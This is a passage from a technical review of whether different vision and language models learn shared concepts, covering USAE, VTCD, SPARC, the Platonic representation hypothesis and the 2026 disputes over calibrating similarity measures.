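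Much of the gap arises because forcing every model to use the same concepts for an image makes the images that activate each concept largely coincide across models. Forcing shared concepts gave 0.73 even without training to reconstruct one model's activations from another's, while that training alone gave 0.26. USAE was also at a disadvantage in this setup, which includes text. It reconstructed DINOv2's activations with an R² of 0.11, compared with 0.77 in its own paper, so it may have fitted poorly.

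Ognev and colleagues tested whether SPARC's agreement across models lasts when each model selects its own concepts. In their language models, the typical correlation between two models' values for a concept fell from 0.94 to 0, because the models agreed on only about a quarter of the dictionary. USAE's typical correlation was also 0. Ognev and colleagues' own method, which uses a single model's selection for all the models half of the time during training, kept a typical correlation of 0.79.

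In *Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, Zhu and Luo (2026) object that the models in USAE and SPARC share only the numbering of concepts, since each model keeps its own vectors. Their method first projects all the models' activations to the same size. It then trains one dictionary that all the models use and a private one for each model, with a learned gate that divides the concepts between the shared and private dictionaries. For the three models in the USAE paper, the shared and private dictionaries together reach an R² of 0.60, and the shared one alone reaches about 0.54. Zhu and Luo compare the 0.54 with 0.20 for USAE across models, but the comparison is uneven because USAE's figure comes from rebuilding one model's activations from another's code, while theirs comes from rebuilding each model's activations from its own code.

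A shared dictionary could also, in principle, hold separate entries for each model. Retrieval is a better test of whether the models use the same entries. It takes one model's shared component for an image and searches for the same image among another model's shared components. Zhu and Luo ran this test with four models, adding ConvNeXt, a convolutional network. The correct image came first about 3 percent of the time, which is low but far above chance with 5,000 images. The shared dictionary's R² stayed at about 0.54, so the result does not seem to depend on all the models being transformers. DINOv2's private concepts were again mostly geometric, which supports the finding from USAE, though the model and photographs were the same.

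### Limits that the USAE paper states

Thasarathan and colleagues list three limitations. Training becomes more sensitive to its settings as the number of models grows, and they had to search for a configuration that worked. This limits the method's advantage over VTCD, whose search also gets harder with each added model. They studied only the last layer of each model, so the results don't show whether the models share concepts at earlier stages or arrive at the shared concepts in the same way. They also couldn't make sense of a small percentage of the concepts, which may still mix several features or may be useful to the models but hard for people to recognise.

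## What the findings say about convergence between models

VTCD and USAE both found concepts that several vision models share. Neither paper measured how models arrange their inputs relative to one another, or how that arrangement changes as models improve. The Platonic representation hypothesis is about both, so the shared concepts shouldn't be taken as evidence for it.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

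Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, argue that networks trained with different objectives and on different kinds of data are converging to a "shared statistical model of reality". In their account, the table of similarities that a model assigns to every pair of inputs converges toward a representation of how likely events in the world are to occur together. A photograph of a dog on a lawn and a caption describing it come from the same event, so a vision model and a language model that each learn which events occur together should end up with similar tables.

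They prove this for an idealised learner that tries to tell pairs of observations that occur close together from random pairs. At its optimum, the similarity of two observations *a* and *b* is, up to a constant,

log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))]

which measures how much more often they occur together than they would by chance. The proof requires every observation to preserve all the information about its event, and captions clearly don't.

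Huh and colleagues suggest three causes of convergence. Training on more tasks leaves fewer representations that work for all of them. Larger models are more likely to be able to express the best representation, if there is one. Deep networks also favour simple solutions, and larger ones do so more strongly.

Huh and colleagues measure convergence by finding each input's nearest neighbours in two models and computing the average share that the models have in common. If five of a photograph's ten nearest neighbours are the same in both, that photograph contributes 0.5. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks agreed more with each other. Language models that predicted text better also agreed more with vision models, but the overlap reached only 0.16. Chance would give about 0.01 with ten neighbours and 1,024 captioned images, so the agreement is real, but most of the neighbours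 still differ. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference.

Thasarathan and colleagues cite the hypothesis as background that makes shared concepts more plausible, but they do not test it. A test would have to compare weaker models with stronger ones, and neither paper orders its models by size or ability. USAE may also assume part of what a test would have to establish. Dhimoila and colleagues point out that concept-extraction methods implicitly assume that models recover a common source behind their inputs. Dictionary methods also assume that this source is sparse, meaning that only a few concepts are present in any one input.

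### Shared concepts with different neighbours

Two models can share every concept and still have different nearest neighbours for the same image, because they can weight the concepts differently. For example, the weights for "animal" and "stripe" might be 3 and 1 in model A, but 1 and 3 in model B.

| Image | Shared code (animal, stripe) | Activation in A | Activation in B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
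| Zebra | (1, 1) | (3, 1) | (1, 3) |
| Horse | (1, 0) | (3, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Striped shirt | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 3) |

One shared code reconstructs both models' activations exactly, so a USAE could have a perfect R² and complete co-firing. Yet the zebra's nearest neighbour in A is the horse, at a distance of 1, while the shirt is 3 away. In B these distances are reversed, so the nearest neighbour is the shirt.

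Yao, Li and Liu (2026) give the general reason in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*. Stretching a model's activation space changes distances and angles, but an SAE still produces the same codes if its encoder and dictionary are adjusted to match.

The example works because the zebra shares exactly one concept with each of the other images. In *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) show that the number of shared attributes largely determines an object's neighbours if the weights stay within a fixed range and noise and interference between attributes are low. Suppose the zebra shared ten concepts with the horse, each with a weight of at least 1, and only its stripes, with a weight of at most 3, with the shirt. The horse would be at most 3 from the zebra and the shirt at least √10, or about 3.16, so the horse would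 be nearer in every such model. The models in the USAE paper may therefore agree on many neighbours too, and the researchers could measure this using only the activations they already had.

### The dispute over what converges

In 2026, several groups disagreed about whether the geometry itself converges. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that a model's width and depth can inflate similarity scores. Global measures give higher scores to wide models, whose activations are long lists of numbers, even when the representations are unrelated. Deep models have more pairs of layers to compare, and researchers often report only the highest-scoring pair.

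To correct for both effects, they shuffled the captions so the captions no longer matched the images, then repeated the whole comparison, including the search for the best pair of layers. They then rescaled the real scores so that zero is a level that scores from shuffled data rarely exceed.

Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of vision and language models. It lowered the correlation between the language models' capability and centered kernel alignment (CKA), a global measure that compares all pairwise similarities at once, from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85, although the models did not agree on the distances to those neighbours. They conclude that models converge on which inputs are near each other, and call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. They found the same pattern between language models and video encoders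 from the VideoMAE family, which includes two of VTCD's four models. In that comparison, neighbour overlap rose clearly only for the two larger video encoders.

You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, object that this comparison changes two things at once, because neighbour overlap is local and ignores distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. They built a global measure that ignores distances. To compute it, they join all the inputs in each model with the shortest possible set of links and count the links that two models share. After calibration, this measure also rose with capability, and the rise flattened as they required closer agreement on distances. But Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, found that about 88 percent of the shared links join an input to its nearest neighbour, so the new measure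 mostly repeats neighbour overlap.

Shi and colleagues also question the calibration, which uses the highest shuffled score from any layer as the chance level. In a hypothetical example, a small model's best layer scores 0.5 and all its layers have a chance level of 0.1, so its calibrated score is (0.5 − 0.1)/(1 − 0.1) = 0.44. A larger model's best layer scores 0.6 with the same chance level, but another of its layers has a chance level of 0.4. Its calibrated score is therefore (0.6 − 0.4)/(1 − 0.4) = 0.33, which makes it look less similar than the small model even though its best layer is more similar.

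They tested this on four families of language models, measuring the trend as the rank correlation between a model's size and its best CKA score, averaged over vision models:

| Family | Trend before calibration | Trend after calibration |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

When the researchers chose the layer in advance, either in the middle or at the end, the calibrated trend kept the same sign in all four families. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question. The evidence hardly supports a stronger conclusion, because two of the families had only three model sizes each.

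The trend in neighbour overlap is not entirely reliable either. For BLOOMZ at the middle layer, preprocessing the activations differently changed the trend from 0.84 to −0.92. The level of overlap also depends on the number of images. With ten neighbours, the typical overlap between vision and language models fell from 0.091 among 256 images to 0.0085 among 16,384, at least partly because the ten nearest images are closer together in a larger set.

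### Why untrained networks matter

Shuffling the inputs shows whether two models are more similar than chance, but not whether training made them similar. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) compared 14 trained language models with versions that had random weights, using 800 reasoning problems. Training had made the models less alike. The average CKA was 0.864 between the random versions and 0.612 between the trained ones, and neighbour overlap fell from 0.592 to 0.435. Usama and Chang conclude that much of the similarity comes from the architecture. Presumably, two problems with many words in common have similar activations even in an untrained network.

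Results from vision models suggest the opposite. Mahner and colleagues found that untrained networks scored near the minimum on their measure of shared dimensions, and Dravid and colleagues had earlier found very few matching neurons in untrained networks. VTCD and USAE use different measures, though, so both methods need their own controls.

VTCD's position concepts might appear in untrained networks. USAE's concept for yellow might too, because an untrained vision transformer still receives the colour of every patch. A simple control would be to train USAE on networks with random weights and compare the R² and co-firing with the published results.

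Using untrained networks as a control for VTCD would require changing the method. VTCD ranks concepts by how much worse a model performs without them, and an untrained network has no performance to lose. One could drop the ranking and match all the concepts in both trained and untrained networks. If the position concepts appeared in both but the tracking concepts appeared only in the trained networks, the tracking concepts would probably come from training.

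### What 162 vision models share

Mahner and colleagues compared 162 models, far more than VTCD or USAE did. They obtained each model's 50 dimensions by approximating its table of similarities between images as *WW*ᵀ, where *W* has no negative entries and each column is one dimension. One dimension might have high values for all photographs of food. For every pair of models, they matched the dimensions one to one and scored each match by squared cosine similarity. A dimension's universality is its average score across the other 161 models, corrected for chance.

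The score is graded, so the study does not give a single percentage of dimensions common to all models. The median score is 0.22.

A model's average universality had almost no correlation with its number of parameters (0.08) or its accuracy on ImageNet (−0.04). Architecture and the amount of training data made no significant difference either. This doesn't fit well with the Platonic hypothesis, but it doesn't contradict Huh and colleagues' result for 78 vision models. They compared models of similar ability with each other, while Mahner and colleagues compared each model with all the others. Strong models could agree more among themselves without agreeing more with weak ones.

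The training task mattered in one comparison of networks with the same architecture and training images. Those trained to recognise objects or scenes had the most widely shared dimensions, and those trained on two-dimensional tasks, such as removing noise, had the least widely shared.

The content of a dimension was a better predictor of its universality. Mahner and colleagues showed people the top photographs for 1,059 dimensions. People found no common theme in 78 percent of the least universal dimensions, compared with 4 percent of the most universal. Of the most universal dimensions, 80 percent had a theme that involved a type of object or another semantic category. USAE's shared concepts for dogs' faces and animals' jaws fit this pattern better than its shared colours do.

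Mahner and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.01) between a dimension's importance and its universality, which conflicts with the USAE paper's report that the most important concepts are also highly universal. They measured importance by removing a dimension and checking how much worse the remaining ones rebuilt the similarity table. Part of the disagreement may come from USAE's measures of importance and universality, which both increase when a concept fires more often.

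Bangachev and colleagues link shared geometry to shared concepts more directly. They trained separate SAEs on 30 representations from text, image and multimodal models, and found that neighbour overlap was usually higher in the SAEs' codes than in the original activations. The few exceptions were slight and mostly involved two representations of the same kind of data, which is the kind of comparison used in VTCD and USAE.

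They also matched the SAEs' features one to one across models. The overall correlation was thousands of standard deviations above the level for shuffled inputs. Each SAE was trained separately, so joint training cannot explain the agreement, though it might in USAE. But with enough data even a weak correlation can be that far above chance, so the test does not show how much of each dictionary the models share.

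### Features, processing stages and circuits

Olah and colleagues' universality claim covers both features and circuits. VTCD and USAE provide evidence about features. VTCD also provides weak evidence about processing stages, since the models it studies tend to have position concepts in early layers, tracking concepts in the middle and event concepts deeper. But the order has exceptions, and models can go through similar stages in different ways. To recognise that someone has dropped a ball, one model might follow the ball's outline and another the hand. USAE covers only the final layers, so it provides no evidence about stages.

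Neither paper provides evidence about shared circuits, because neither traces how a model computes one concept from others. Three of the models studied with VTCD mark a container before an object drops into it. To test whether they share a circuit for this, researchers would have to compare the connections from earlier concepts, perhaps "container" and "moving object", in each model.

Usama and Chang divided each language model at the layer where a probe could first predict whether its answer would be correct. The average CKA between models, a measure of how similar their representations are, was 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it. Usama and Chang therefore expect findings about circuits that process the input to carry over between models, but not findings about later reasoning. They predicted this from the similarity scores without tracing the circuits, and similar representations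 are a poor substitute for tracing them.

They also found that models can share information without using it much. A probe trained to predict whether one model's answers were correct was right 66 percent of the time on other models, slightly above the 62.9 percent from always guessing the more common outcome. Removing this information changed only 1.5 to 5.5 percent of the models' answers.

Landau and Keren (2026) raise a related problem about meaning in *The Concept of Representation in ML*. If a horse in poor light triggers the same internal state as a dog, correlation alone cannot settle whether the state represents dogs or something broader. They argue that the answer depends on how the rest of the system uses the state, and that finding out requires causal evidence. Mask overlap and co-firing provide only correlational evidence.

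### How strongly the two papers support universality

The best argument for convergence is that two methods with different weaknesses give compatible results. Joint training might create some of USAE's shared concepts, but VTCD finds its concepts in each model separately. VTCD's search might pick up chance overlaps, but a USAE code from one model partly reconstructs another model's activations, even for images outside the training set. The models learned from labels, captions or unlabelled data, so no single type of training explains the agreement. Results from the separately trained SAEs of Bangachev and colleagues also support convergence.

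Even if all of this is right, the agreement could come from the photographs. Pictures of dogs, grass and sky form obvious groups, and almost any method of compressing them might find some of these. The models are also a narrow sample, since all seven are transformers and researchers built them for tasks that people care about. Huh and colleagues themselves list that choice of tasks as a possible reason for convergence.

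The objection about photographs is less damaging than it looks, because the Platonic hypothesis also attributes convergence to the world that the data come from. A feature can therefore come from the data and still be universal. Finding the same matches in untrained networks or raw pixels would be more damaging. Neither Derpanis paper reports such a test, but Mahner and colleagues tested untrained networks and raw pixels with their own measure, and both scored near the minimum.

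So far, the results support a shared core of features much better than they support the claim that networks learn the same features throughout. Co-firing is low even for USAE's most important concepts, and most USAE concepts lack a close match in separately trained SAEs. Some of these gaps may be errors of the method, but no one has yet measured those errors.
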